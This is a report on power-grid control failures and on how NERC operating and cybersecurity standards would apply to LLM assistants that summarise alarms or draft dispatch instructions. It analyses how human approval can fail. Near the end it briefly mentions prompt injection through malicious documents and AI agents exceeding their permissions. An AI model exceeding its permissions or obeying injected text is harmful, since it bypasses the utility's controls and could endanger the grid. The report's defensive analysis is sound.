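The Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the California desert, relied on two transformers at a substation in the Coachella Valley. Forty-four minutes before the disturbance, its contingency analysis showed that losing one would overload the other enough for protective equipment to disconnect it. The program indicated this only by changing a colour on a page that the operator did not have open. It gave no audible alarm or pop-up warning.

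At 15:27:39 a major line from Arizona tripped after a technician skipped a step while isolating equipment at a substation. The power it had carried moved to other routes, including the district's smaller lines, and both transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. Their emergency rating was 110 per cent of normal and their protection disconnected them at 127 per cent, so operators had almost no time to respond once an overload began. More lines, transformers and generators then tripped, until San Diego lost its last connection to the rest of the grid.

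Other control rooms lacked working tools. Arizona Public Service, which operated the failed line, had a state estimator and contingency analysis, but neither was operational. Its staff used a manual of advance studies, which did not cover the loss of this line together with the generators that were out that day. Another operator, part of the Western Area Power Administration, lost its contingency analysis more than half an hour before the disturbance and told nobody. The regional reliability coordinator's software showed violations on that operator's grid, but the coordinator didn't know that the operator could not see them.

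Arizona Public Service also did harm by confidently telling the coordinator over the telephone that the line would be back within minutes. Reconnecting it took two hours. The utility's operators did not know that the outage had created such a large difference in phase angle (the timing of the alternating current) between the line's two ends that a protective relay would have prevented reconnection. The coordinator believed them and took no specific action on the main alternative route into San Diego, which was carrying more and more power.

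Working software would not have solved every problem. Some utilities' programs covered only one or two substations beyond their own borders, so the irrigation district could not see that the line from Arizona had failed. Two models maintained for the western grid also had different impedances (opposition to current) for the Coachella Valley transformers. One value was twice the other, which changed the transformers' calculated load by about 16 per cent. A program can therefore run without error and still miscalculate the load on a particular transformer.

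FERC and NERC recommended more data sharing, frequent use of real-time tools and prompt notice to the coordinator whenever contingency analysis stops. The irrigation district now requires its operators to keep the analysis results on display at all times, and it began working with a supplier on an audible alarm. NERC later required transmission operators to ensure that real-time conditions are assessed at least every 30 minutes.

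An assistant that read every contingency result and flagged the worst might have helped that day, but so might the audible alarm, which is much simpler to test. It is unclear whether either would have changed the outcome, because FERC and NERC found that the district had seen the same warning on several days that summer and had consistently planned to act only after the first transformer failed.

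### Australia, 24 January 2021

The Australian failure caused no blackout. It began at 13:44, when an operator at AEMO silenced a repeating alarm twice, about 25 seconds apart, as normal practice allowed. The two actions triggered a software bug. According to AEMO's *Final Report* (2021), AEMO eventually lost SCADA for the whole of its eastern and southern market.

AEMO ran its control system at two sites, in New South Wales and Queensland, each with a main server and a standby. Software copied every change to all four servers so that any of them could take over. This time, it copied the operator's two actions to Queensland, but the copies that reached both standby servers were corrupted. Alarm programs crashed, but the main servers kept trying to send them data, and queues grew until communication links began to drop out.

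Within minutes, at 13:47, one server's data were 15.7 seconds late, but AEMO had set no alarm for such delays. Snowy Hydro, a generating company, noticed late control signals from about 13:56 and called AEMO's support staff at 15:17. At 15:46 all SCADA data had failed, become suspect or slowed badly. Staff could not switch control to Queensland because its servers had the same problem. Data began updating normally again at 16:41, after 55 minutes.

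The grid stayed within its limits because AEMO had other ways to run it. Staff asked generators to follow targets from the market software, which was still running, instead of automatic control signals. Local transmission companies monitored their own networks with separate SCADA systems and reported changes by telephone. Many generators also adjusted their output automatically when they detected frequency changes, by up to 1,157 MW in total. The timing was also fortunate, since AEMO learned of a bushfire that had tripped several lines in South Australia at 16:45, just as its screens were recovering.

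The dispatch software kept calculating targets, but some of its inputs were frozen. Where it could no longer get a generator's current output, it started from the previous target. For some other data, it could use the last good value for up to 72 hours. Two limits on the Queensland network relied on out-of-date line ratings, which normally changed with conditions. These limits restricted several generators, and the Queensland price reached $15,000 per megawatt-hour for one five-minute interval.

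AEMO had known about a potential bug for four days before the failure. It reported the problem to the supplier, GE, on 20 January and received advice about a patch the next day. It planned to install the patch in March because it did not yet know what triggered the error, or that a fault on a standby server could affect a main one. It installed the patch soon after the failure, decided to add alarms for delayed data and agreed to review with GE how its servers copied changes.

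### How often control software fails

The same AEMO report lists eleven incidents involving its IT systems or those of a transmission company between October 2019 and May 2021. They lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour, and six of them illustrate the range of causes:

| Date | What went wrong | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2019 | All AEMO's SCADA data froze | 14 minutes | Staff sent an update to the live system by mistake |
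| 21 January 2020 | AEMO missed two dispatch runs | About 10 minutes | Staff moved market software to a virtual machine |
| 28 January 2020 | Demand estimate for New South Wales was wrong | 75 minutes | Suspect data arrived from a solar farm |
| 16 April 2020 | No generators received instructions for routine frequency control | 1 hour | Staff switched control sites for database work |
| 24 January 2021 | AEMO lost SCADA across the market | 55 minutes | Known software bug |
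| 16 February 2021 | AusNet and AEMO lost SCADA data for Victoria | 64 minutes | Storage drives exceeded a run-time limit |

Three of the eleven incidents began during planned work on software or databases. AEMO selected the incidents as notable, so they do not give a reliable failure rate, but they show that changes are a common source of trouble even at an organisation with two control sites and experienced staff.

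Such failures have continued. AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) covers incidents from January 2021 to November 2023. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* counts 18 of them. One of the most serious occurred in April 2023, when network equipment failed at both the main and backup data centres of AusNet, Victoria's transmission company. According to AEMO's *Final Report* (2024), this cut off all SCADA data from the state's transmission network and led AEMO to suspend the spot market. WattClarity reported that AEMO also suspended the New South Wales spot market in March 2026, after another SCADA problem interrupted normal dispatch and pricing.

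### Old faults in a new program

An assistant that summarises alarms could fail without warning, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did. If its data feed stopped, it would receive no new alarms and might report that conditions were normal. A good check would be to send a harmless test alarm through the entire system every few minutes and confirm that it appears in the assistant's summary. This would be better than a heartbeat, the regular signal engineers often use to confirm that a program is running, because FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed that its processes were running even though the alarms had failed. A test every five minutes would have exposed the failure by about 14:20, more than an hour before FirstEnergy's operators realised that something was wrong with the EMS.

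Old data would be even harder to notice in a summary than on a screen. In FirstEnergy's control room, paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and nobody appears to have noticed. The flat lines were at least a clue, whereas a sentence such as "the line is at 82 per cent of its rating" reads the same whether the measurement is four seconds or forty minutes old. The software that supplies the model's data should therefore attach a time to each value and withhold any that are too old.

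A verifier needs the same protection. After FirstEnergy's first line failed, one of MISO's monitoring tools still treated it as in service, so it did not predict the overload that the next failure would cause. A verifier relying on the same outdated data could approve an action that the real grid could not withstand. Fresh data can also be wrong. In June 2021, incorrect SCADA values entered Australian dispatch calculations for four five-minute intervals, and AEMO had to replace the prices afterwards, according to its *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021).

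A rule that required a long audit before every software change would prevent some faults and prolong others. AEMO's mistaken update in 2019 supports strict testing before any new version goes into use, but its 2021 failure happened while a known bug was waiting for the next round of patches. Regulators could limit the damage by letting system operators switch the assistant off at any time without approval, so that they never have to keep using a faulty version while waiting for permission to replace it.

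Switching off the assistant is safe only if the control room can manage without it. A second copy of the same model is a poor fallback, because it would receive the same alarms and might make the same mistake. AusNet had a similar problem in Victoria in February 2021, when its SCADA servers all failed within about two hours because they used the same type of storage drive with the same fault. The best fallback for a language model is probably the original alarm list and operators who still practise reading it. Operators may practise less if the assistant works well for months, so training would have to include shifts without it.

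### A plausible but wrong explanation

FirstEnergy's alarm program produced nothing after it failed, but a language model can produce a convincing false account of events. It might attribute a group of alarms to a faulty meter when a line has tripped, and give sensible reasons. The control-room operator would not know about the trip and, with an explanation for the alarms, might stop looking for the real cause.

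People already give plausible but wrong accounts of grid conditions. FirstEnergy's operators attributed the voltage problems to their neighbours, and Arizona Public Service promised a quick reconnection that was physically impossible. In both cases the speakers were competent but lacked one important fact, and listeners had little reason to doubt them. Investigators could not reasonably have expected certainty from anyone on those calls. The usual remedy is to compare the explanation with independent evidence, as FirstEnergy did when it finally checked the positions of its circuit breakers after a further call from AEP.

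A language model may make that comparison less likely, because an operator who has read hundreds of correct summaries has good reason to trust the next one. If two people on the same shift consult the same assistant, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. The effect could also reach neighbouring utilities if they used similar models and shared the explanations by telephone.

The blackout of 14 August 2003 also provides a serious argument for LLM assistance. FirstEnergy already had the evidence it needed to understand the situation that day. Its EMS still held correct readings, and its staff had received calls about line trips and voltage spikes. But they rarely shared this information with one another, they kept separate handwritten logs, and one important operator sat across the hall. A program that read the breaker positions and the notes from every call could have connected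 this evidence long before 15:42, without relying on tired or busy people to remember it all.

Its success would have depended largely on its data. An assistant connected to the alarm list would have found no new alarms after 14:14 and might have dismissed AEP's calls, as the operators did. One connected directly to the breaker readings could have reported at 15:05 that a major line was open. But a simple program that compared breaker positions with the alarm list would have detected the stalled alarms more reliably, because it would not have needed to interpret anything. The stronger case for a language model is that it could combine those readings with telephone calls and written logs, which conventional software handles badly.

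Regulators could therefore test an assistant by replaying the afternoon of 14 August, with the alarm feed frozen at 14:14 and the telephone calls arriving at their actual times, to see when it first reports that the alarms are unreliable. Variants could include the Arizona utility's false assurance or the tree crew's mistaken line name. The assistant should report the conflict between the sources and say which measurement would resolve it. If it gave only the most likely explanation, it would be repeating the operators' mistake.

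## What operating standards ask of tools and of the people who use them

NERC's operating standards set duties for organisations and their staff, and mostly let them choose their own tools. Five groups of requirements matter most for dispatch, and none was written with language models in mind. How they apply to an LLM assistant depends on whether its output counts as an assessment, an alarm or an instruction, and on who acts on it.

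| Standard | Main requirement | How an assistant could fit | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP-001-6 and IRO-008-3 | A real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes | Summarise results that the control-room operator also reviews | Whether software alone can perform the assessment |
| TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i) | Procedures for data and analysis quality, and a monitor for alarm failures | Carry quality warnings into every summary | Whether a summary counts as analysis, and how accurate it must be |
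| COM-002-4 | Set protocols for operating instructions, with repeat-back when people speak them | Draft the instruction and compare the reply with it | Instructions that software speaks or sends |
| PER-003-2 | Certified people in real-time operating positions | Advise a certified operator | How much of the work software may do under that person |
| PER-005-2 | Training based on a list of reliability tasks | Add the review of model advice to the list | Whether a new model version changes a task |

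### Assessments every 30 minutes

TOP-001-6, NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, requires each transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. IRO-008-3 places the same duty on reliability coordinators. NERC defines the assessment as using real-time data to evaluate existing conditions and those that would follow a contingency. The *Standards Roadmap Milestone* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's system operator, lists both versions as enforceable in the province from 1 April 2024.

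The state estimator and contingency analysis supply most of the information for a Real-time Assessment. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the assessment as a "(human) assessment" of those programs' results and other information. That is one regional entity's guidance, and the standard, TOP-001-6, does not specify who or what must do the assessing. If a model reads 400 contingency results and writes "no violations", and the control-room operator reads only that sentence, then by ReliabilityFirst's description no assessment has taken place. The wording of TOP-001-6 would still allow the utility to reply that its software performed one.

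NERC suggests evidence such as checklists and computer logs with the time of each assessment, but these can be complete even if nobody understood the results. In September 2011, the Imperial Irrigation District's contingency analysis ran as it should have, but nobody had the page showing its results open. A utility could produce better evidence by having the operator review the list of overloads before the model's summary appears.

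NERC requires a transmission operator to start its plan for correcting a breach of a system operating limit when monitoring or an assessment identifies one. If contingency analysis finds a breach but the model leaves it out of a summary, an auditor could reasonably argue that the utility committed a further violation by identifying the problem and failing to respond. The transmission operator must also follow the most restrictive limit where calculated limits differ, so an assistant that looks up limits in manuals should search for conflicting values instead of stopping at the first match.

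TOP-001-6 also covers outages of "monitoring and assessment capabilities". The transmission operator must tell its reliability coordinator about all planned outages of these capabilities, and about unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more. It must give control-room operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of them. If an assistant counts as one of these capabilities, the staff on shift could stop a supplier from taking it down for an update during a storm. The standard does not list the programs that count, but a utility that used the assistant for its assessments would find it hard to argue that the assistant did not.

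Utilities already need a way to complete an assessment when their usual tools fail. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments*, guidance for earlier versions of the standards, gives examples of how to do this after losing contingency analysis or the entire energy management system (EMS). NERC's slides, *Real-time Assessments* (2021), recommend deciding in advance when to switch to the backup method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and training staff with drills. If only the assistant fails, operators can go back to reading the contingency results themselves.

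Operators will likely have more results to read. PJM's *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026) describes a NERC project to include the combined effect of distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels, in operational assessments and real-time monitoring. A ballot on the draft standards was due to close on 7 August 2026. Longer lists of results make a good summary more useful, but they also make its omissions harder for an operator to notice.

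### The quality of data, analysis and alarms

TOP-010-1(i) applies to transmission operators and balancing authorities. IRO-018-1(i), NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, sets similar duties for reliability coordinators. Both require a procedure for managing the quality of real-time data, including criteria for judging the data, a way to show control-room operators its quality, and steps for resolving problems with whoever supplies the data.

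A model's summary could omit a warning that a value is suspect as easily as it could omit the value's age. The software that sends data to the model could attach a quality code and a timestamp to each value, and a separate program could check that the code appears wherever the summary uses the value.

Transmission operators and reliability coordinators also need a procedure for evaluating the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments. For a state estimator, the criteria might include whether the program reached a solution and how closely it matches the measurements. If a model's summary is part of the analysis, the utility has to set criteria for it too. This is the closest these standards come to an accuracy requirement for an LLM assistant. But each utility chooses its own criteria, and a utility that treats the summary as a display rather than as part of the analysis may decide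 that the summary needs none.

A tool's overall accuracy can hide how many problems it misses. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional entity Texas RE, Dziho (2026) trained a small conventional model to predict which points on a 180-node network were at risk of voltage problems. It classified 84 per cent of the test points correctly but missed 5 of the 21 at risk. Dziho built the model as a teaching example from a single snapshot of the network, so these results do not show how a working product would perform, but they illustrate why a utility should set a separate limit on missed problems.

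Both standards also require the kind of alarm-failure monitor that FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. If operators see only alarms that a model has filtered or grouped, the model is arguably part of the alarm processor and needs the same monitoring. A monitor can detect that the program has stopped producing summaries, but usually not that the model is explaining alarms wrongly. The requirement does not clearly treat such an error as a failure.

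### Operating instructions and repeat-back

Misunderstandings cause a substantial share of mistakes in grid operation. NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification* cites a review of nearly 400 switching mishaps, which attributed about 19 per cent of errors to communication failures. A separate study of dispatchers at 18 utilities found that the share was 18 per cent.

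COM-002-4, NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, is meant to reduce these errors. It applies to Operating Instructions, which NERC defines as commands by real-time operating personnel to change or preserve the condition or output of grid equipment. Discussing options does not count, so a model can suggest ways to relieve an overload without issuing an Operating Instruction.

When one person gives another a spoken instruction, the receiver must repeat it, though not necessarily word for word, or ask to hear it again. The issuer then confirms the reply or corrects it. If the receiver does not answer or does not understand, the issuer must act another way. Organisations must train operators in these protocols before letting them issue instructions, and must review at least once a year how well staff follow the protocols.

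FERC (2015) approved the standard with two approaches to enforcement. In normal conditions, auditors look mainly at training, the yearly review and any corrective action. In an emergency, a single failure to use repeat-back is a violation.

An assistant could transcribe the call and compare the reply with the instruction. It might flag that a plant repeated "113 megawatts" when the operator had said "130". The operator would still have to confirm or correct the reply, since speech recognition can make the same mistake as a person. The assistant could also check that an instruction uses the agreed names for lines between neighbouring grids and includes the time wherever the organisation's protocol requires it.

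COM-002-4 has a gap in its requirements for written instructions, whether or not a language model drafts them. Its rules on language, time and equipment names apply to written instructions, but its repeat-back requirement covers only speech. The issuer of a message sent to several parties at once must confirm that at least one of them received it, but there is no equivalent requirement for a written instruction to a single plant. A utility that lets a model draft such instructions could close the gap itself by requiring the plant to reply with the equipment name, the new output and the deadline.

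### Credentials and training

PER-003-2 requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. NERC defines the holder of such a position as an individual, so a language model cannot fill one. The standard does not limit how much of the work a certified person may leave to software, so a utility could meet the literal requirement by having a certified operator approve whatever the model proposes.

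PER-005-2 has more to do with how people use an assistant. An organisation must list the real-time reliability tasks its operators perform, review the list every year and base their training on it. It must verify at least once that each operator can do the tasks assigned to them. It must verify this again within six months of adding or changing a task.

Checking a model's advice against contingency results is arguably a new task, so an organisation should add it to the list. The six-month allowance is long for a tool that could influence dispatch on its first day, and a careful utility would verify its operators' skills before then. It is less clear whether changing the model counts as changing the task. The task may keep its name, but operators who have learned to spot one model's typical mistakes may be worse at spotting the next one's.

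The standard also requires training for some support staff, including those who assess outages or determine operating limits. It does not clearly cover an engineer who edits the model's standing instructions.

NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of more senior ones. It also listed economic dispatch among possible uses, though NERC called the list preliminary and noted that its sources included some AI-generated information. The staffing argument is reasonable because utilities have trouble finding skilled workers, but less experienced operators are also less likely to notice when the tool is wrong, which weakens human approval as a safeguard.

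### A model drafts a redispatch instruction

In the earlier two-line example, a city needs 300 MW. A distant plant supplies 200 MW over two lines, and a plant in the city supplies the other 100 MW. Suppose hot weather cuts each line's rating from 200 MW to 170 MW. Each line carries only 100 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry 200 MW. An LLM assistant finds this in the contingency results and drafts two instructions, one to raise the city plant to 130 MW and one to lower the distant plant to 170 MW, both by 14:20. This costs an extra $900 an hour. A certified control-room operator agrees with the change and telephones the plants.

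The operator gives each plant an Operating Instruction with its new output and a deadline. The plant repeats both, and the operator confirms them. NERC requires the plant to comply unless the instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A plant that cannot comply must say so. Suspecting a mistake does not exempt a plant from complying, although a sensible plant operator would question an instruction that looked wrong.

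Repeat-back can catch a mishearing, but not a mistake in the instruction. Suppose a plant is running at 100 MW and the draft says "raise output by 130 MW" instead of "to 130 MW". The control-room operator reads it aloud, the plant repeats it accurately and the operator confirms it, so both people have followed COM-002-4. If the plant has enough capacity, it would then raise its output to 230 MW, leaving total generation 100 MW above demand. Even a verifier would miss the error if it tested the correct target of 130 MW and the model then worded the instruction wrongly. Software should therefore copy the numbers in the instruction directly from the action that the verifier tested.

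The organisation registered with NERC is always responsible for complying with the standards. FERC considered a similar question in 2015, about transmission owners that carry out tasks for a registered operator such as PJM. It relied on NERC's explanation that "[r]esponsibility will always rest with the entity registered with NERC" as the transmission operator. If a transmission owner failed to use repeat-back, the registered entity would be responsible for the violation. FERC was discussing companies, but a utility could hardly expect more leniency for delegating the task to software. NERC also explained that auditors check delegation agreements for gaps in performance. They could check an assistant's permissions and supplier contract for the same gaps.

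If the operator approves the text and a synthetic voice reads it over the telephone, the command is probably still the operator's. But the repeat-back requirement covers "person-to-person" instructions, and here the plant is talking to a program. Current practice assumes a person at each end. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, a set of rules from a utility in Washington State, requires speakers to identify themselves by name. The safest arrangement would be for the program to identify itself as software acting for a named operator, who stays on the line to confirm the reply.

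If the model chooses an action and sends it electronically without approval, the result is hard to describe as a command by operating personnel. NERC's explanation of a late draft of COM-002-4 makes clear that the definition of Operating Instruction was not intended to cover instructions from one computer system to another. That exclusion is sensible for automatic generation control, since nobody expects a power plant to repeat back a signal every few seconds. For a language model, the exclusion has the odd result that greater autonomy would remove the repeat-back requirement and probably also the plant's duty to comply under TOP-001-6, which applies only to Operating Instructions. Market rules or a contract might still require the plant to follow the signal.

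The registered organisation would remain responsible for the result. TOP-001-6 requires a transmission operator to maintain reliability through "its own actions" or by issuing Operating Instructions, and NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard gives reliability coordinators a similar choice. An automatic command would most naturally count as the organisation's own action.

### How reliable is human approval?

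NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations advised that the operator should have the final input. It also warned that repeatedly accepting a tool's recommendations can turn approval into a habit. Switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing grid equipment, were the least adopted use in a survey the paper reported. That survey had only 47 responses and is now two years old, so it is a poor guide to what utilities are trying today. Regulatory staff still favour human approval. One of them, Dziho, recommended human review of AI recommendations in March 2026 and called AI a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators.

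The pace of dispatch helps explain NERC's warning. An operator who approves a solution every five minutes makes 144 approvals in a 12-hour shift. If one solution in 1,000 has a serious error, the operator will encounter one about every seven shifts, after roughly a thousand approvals that turned out well.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. The best-known experiments on it come from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), gave 80 students a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to mention, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent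 of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

Students are not certified grid operators, but professionals make similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found both kinds of error. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that supported the automated warning when none had appeared. A control-room operator who is asked why they approved a bad instruction might therefore give an honest but inaccurate answer.

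People seem to check automation less well when it has a steady record of success. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while automation watched the engines. Volunteers noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low reliability. An assistant that is right for months is closer to the automation with constant reliability.

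These rates show how little protection an approval button might add, although they do not apply directly to a power control room, where operators have years of training and colleagues beside them. If a model makes 100 wrong proposals in 10,000 and operators approve 65 per cent of the wrong ones, 65 wrong actions go ahead. A regulator should therefore ask what share of wrong proposals operators reject, because a record that a person approved every action does not show this.

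### Making approval more than a habit

Defenders of human approval can reply that these experiments tested poor working conditions as much as human nature. When Parasuraman and colleagues repeated their task with engine monitoring as the volunteers' only job, the volunteers noticed nearly all the failures. This result supports limiting operators' workload. A utility could cap the number of proposals an operator receives in an hour, or assign a second person to review them when the control room is busy.

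Training can help too. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) studied 24 people who used a diagnostic aid in a process-control simulation. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though the training did not remove the problem completely. Trainers could include plausible but wrong LLM proposals in simulator sessions, such as an instruction that relieves one overload but breaks the N-1 rule elsewhere.

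Explanations have a weaker record. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. A fluent paragraph from a language model could easily have the same effect. A display would be more useful if it showed the operator evidence from outside the model, such as the affected line's flow before and after the proposed action, the worst contingency and the age of the measurements.

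The order in which information appears also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. A control room could use this approach for switching and large redispatches, where a mistake could do serious harm, and avoid it for routine changes. If routine changes also required the extra step, operators would have good reason to resent the tool and might click through the step as quickly as they click approve.

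### Advice only, or limited automatic action?

One reason to keep a model in an advisory role is that a certified operator can use information that never reached the model, such as a call from a crew standing beside a damaged line. The operator can also refuse to act when the situation doesn't make sense. If the model is wrong, the operator has at least one chance to stop the error before it affects equipment. Existing rules on credentials, training and repeat-back fit this arrangement, so a utility can adopt an advisory tool without waiting for new standards.

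Supporters of limited automatic action argue that rushed approval can be worse than none. An operator who has ten seconds to review a proposal cannot check it properly, but will probably be blamed if it fails. Waiting for approval can also do harm. In the 2011 Southwest disturbance, two important transformers disconnected within 40 seconds of the first line trip, too soon for anyone to read and approve a recommendation. Engineers could instead limit the model to a small range of actions and prove in advance that the grid can withstand any of them.

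The two-line example shows what such a guarantee might cost. Suppose the lines are back at their normal rating of 200 MW, and a model can discharge up to 20 MW from a battery beside the distant plant without approval. To always stay within the N-1 limit, the operator would have to hold the distant plant at 180 MW instead of 200 MW and buy another 20 MW from the city plant. This costs an extra $600 an hour whenever the battery is idle. In return, the model cannot overload the remaining line after a failure, even if it discharges the battery at the worst possible moment. The guarantee depends on the line's rating at the time, and on no other program using the same margin.

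NERC already accepts automatic action with much larger effects. Remedial action schemes detect conditions that engineers have defined in advance and respond, for example by disconnecting a generator. Under another NERC standard, PRC-012-2, a reliability coordinator must review a new scheme before it enters service. This is a useful precedent, but a language model does not easily fit the definition of a remedial action scheme, because nobody has listed every condition to which it might respond.

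The speed argument also favours conventional automation over language models. A model that takes several seconds to read data and call its tools is a poor choice for an emergency that needs a response within two seconds. A fixed scheme would be faster and much easier to test. Limited autonomy makes more sense for frequent, small and reversible adjustments, where operators would otherwise have to approve hundreds of nearly identical requests. A person should decide on large redispatches and switching, with enough time and independent information to reject what the model proposes.

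## Cybersecurity rules for software that can affect the grid

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards set cybersecurity requirements for the computers that run the North American grid. (Europe has a separate cybersecurity code for electricity.) How many of the requirements apply to an LLM assistant depends mainly on whether its failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. If it would, the utility has to protect the assistant about as strictly as its energy management system (EMS), which is very hard if the model runs in the cloud. Otherwise, few of the requirements may apply.

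### The 15-minute test

Utilities start by classifying individual devices. A programmable device is a BES (bulk electric system, roughly the high-voltage grid) Cyber Asset if its being "rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused" would harm equipment the grid relies on within 15 minutes of the device acting wrongly or failing to act when needed. A device that breaks in March and is first needed in July can therefore still meet the test. The utility must ignore any backup for the affected equipment. FERC approved this test in 2013, and Texas RE's *CIP Cyber Assets and Virtualization* shows a later version that extends it to virtual machines.

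The utility groups these devices into systems and ranks each system as high, medium or low impact. Those at a reliability coordinator's main control centre are high impact. Low-impact systems have fewer requirements. They make up most of the systems across the grid, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

An assistant that can send commands to equipment clearly meets the test, because a wrong command to a circuit breaker takes effect in seconds. If a separate program holds the control credentials, the utility could argue for classifying the model's computer less strictly, but that argument is weak if the program accepts most of the model's proposals.

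An assistant that only drafts actions is harder to classify. In the earlier example, the assistant drafted an instruction for a plant to raise its output "by 130 MW" instead of "to 130 MW". A plant that can add 10 MW a minute would finish that increase in 13 minutes. The utility could argue that the control-room operator caused the harm by approving the draft, and the definition does not specify whether human approval rules out the assistant as a cause. People in the automation experiments often followed wrong advice, so it would be unwise to assume that it does.

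A read-only assistant that looks up procedures on an office computer almost certainly falls outside the test. One that summarises alarms might fall within it if operators have stopped reading the original alarm list, because a summary that omits an overload could delay their response. Losing the summary would change little if they still read the list.

Since the test concerns what would happen when the device is needed, a careful utility would plan for such delays to do harm within 15 minutes. A utility might argue that harm takes longer, citing August 2003, when FirstEnergy's second major line failed 27 minutes after its first. But the 2011 disturbance in the US Southwest moved much faster.

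Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about the CIP standards, takes a narrower view. In *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?*, he argues that a cloud service meets the current definition only if it has a real-time effect on the grid, which he thinks implies a direct connection to a sensor or actuator. An assistant without such a connection would then fall outside the definition, however much operators relied on it. But alarm displays and contingency analysis do not operate equipment either, and NERC's classification guidance lists both among the functions a utility should consider. An assistant that has replaced the alarm list does the same job and should get the same classification.

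An assistant's classification can therefore change even if its software doesn't. For example, operators might read every alarm in January but only the assistant's summaries by September. Utilities must review their classifications at least every 15 months, and a log of how often operators open the original alarm list would be useful evidence.

The rules that apply also depend on where the assistant runs. If a utility installs a read-only assistant on a server inside the protected network around a high- or medium-impact system, the server becomes a Protected Cyber Asset, even if it does not meet the 15-minute test. The utility must then meet many of the same requirements for the server as for the system itself.

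### What a local or hosted model could show

CIP-005 requires an electronic security perimeter, a boundary around the control network where the utility permits only connections it can justify. A utility that runs the model on its own servers can show an auditor the network diagram and the firewall rules. If the model is hosted in the cloud, every question and answer crosses the boundary. The utility can show that its firewall allows traffic to only one address, but it cannot directly show who can access the computers at that address.

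The remote-access rules in CIP-005 have a similar limit. According to *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025), people who log in from outside must go through an intermediate computer, with encryption and more than one proof of identity. The utility must also be able to see a supplier's active sessions and cut them off. These rules work well when a supplier's engineer logs in to repair a local model. But an engineer who changes a hosted model works on the supplier's own computers, so the utility has no session to see or cut off and can only disconnect the service.

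A hosted agent that calls tools inside the control network would not need multi-factor authentication, because NERC's established definition of interactive remote access covers access by people, not automatic communication between systems. The utility would still have to be able to detect the supplier's connection and end it.

CIP-007 covers the security of each machine, including open network ports, security patches, protection against malicious code, logs and user accounts. A utility with a local model can produce evidence for all of these, though this may take considerable work because the software that runs a model often has many open-source components. A utility with a hosted model would normally get a certificate or an outside auditor's report on the supplier. Such a report may be good evidence that the supplier runs its data centre well, but the current standard requires evidence about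 particular devices.

Malicious text in a document can change the output of a language model that reads it, a risk specific to these models that conventional malware protection does not cover. Account permissions also matter more than usual, because AI developers disclosed several cases in 2026 of agents exceeding their permissions. The utility should therefore enforce limits through the assistant's account and network access, so that a mistake by the model cannot change them.

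CIP-011 protects information that could help someone attack a control system, such as network addresses and security settings. It applies to an assistant that handles such information even if the assistant does not meet the 15-minute test. Texas RE's *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026) describes how the rules changed from being based on designated storage locations to being based on objectives, with a companion requirement in CIP-004 to control access. The revised rules have allowed utilities to keep protected information in the cloud since January 2024. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, most have been reluctant to try because they lack solid guidance on what documents a supplier must provide.

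Protecting grid information is harder with a hosted language model than with ordinary cloud storage. A utility can encrypt a stored file and keep the key, so the supplier can't read it. But a hosted model normally has to process readable text, so the supplier's computers decrypt each question at some point. The utility could remove addresses and device names before sending the data, or show that the supplier deletes the text afterwards. Local hosting avoids the transfer, but the utility still has to control who can read the assistant's logs. If it has fine-tuned the model on protected information, it should protect the model file too, since a model can sometimes reproduce its training data.

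CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for assessing suppliers before it buys from them. The plan must cover matters such as notice of security incidents and disclosure of known weaknesses. NERC wrote the first version of the standard after FERC ordered it to address supply-chain risks. CIP-010 requires the utility to verify, before installing software, that it came from the right source and that nobody altered it on the way, if the supplier provides a way to do so.

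For a local model, the utility can check the downloaded file against the supplier's digital signature and keep a record of the result. This proves that the supplier released the file, but it does not measure the quality of the model's advice. With a hosted model, the utility downloads no model file, so it has nothing to check. Its evidence would have to come from the contract, but a note in NERC's *CIP-010-4* excludes both contract terms and the supplier's performance from the scope of that check.

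### When the supplier changes a hosted model

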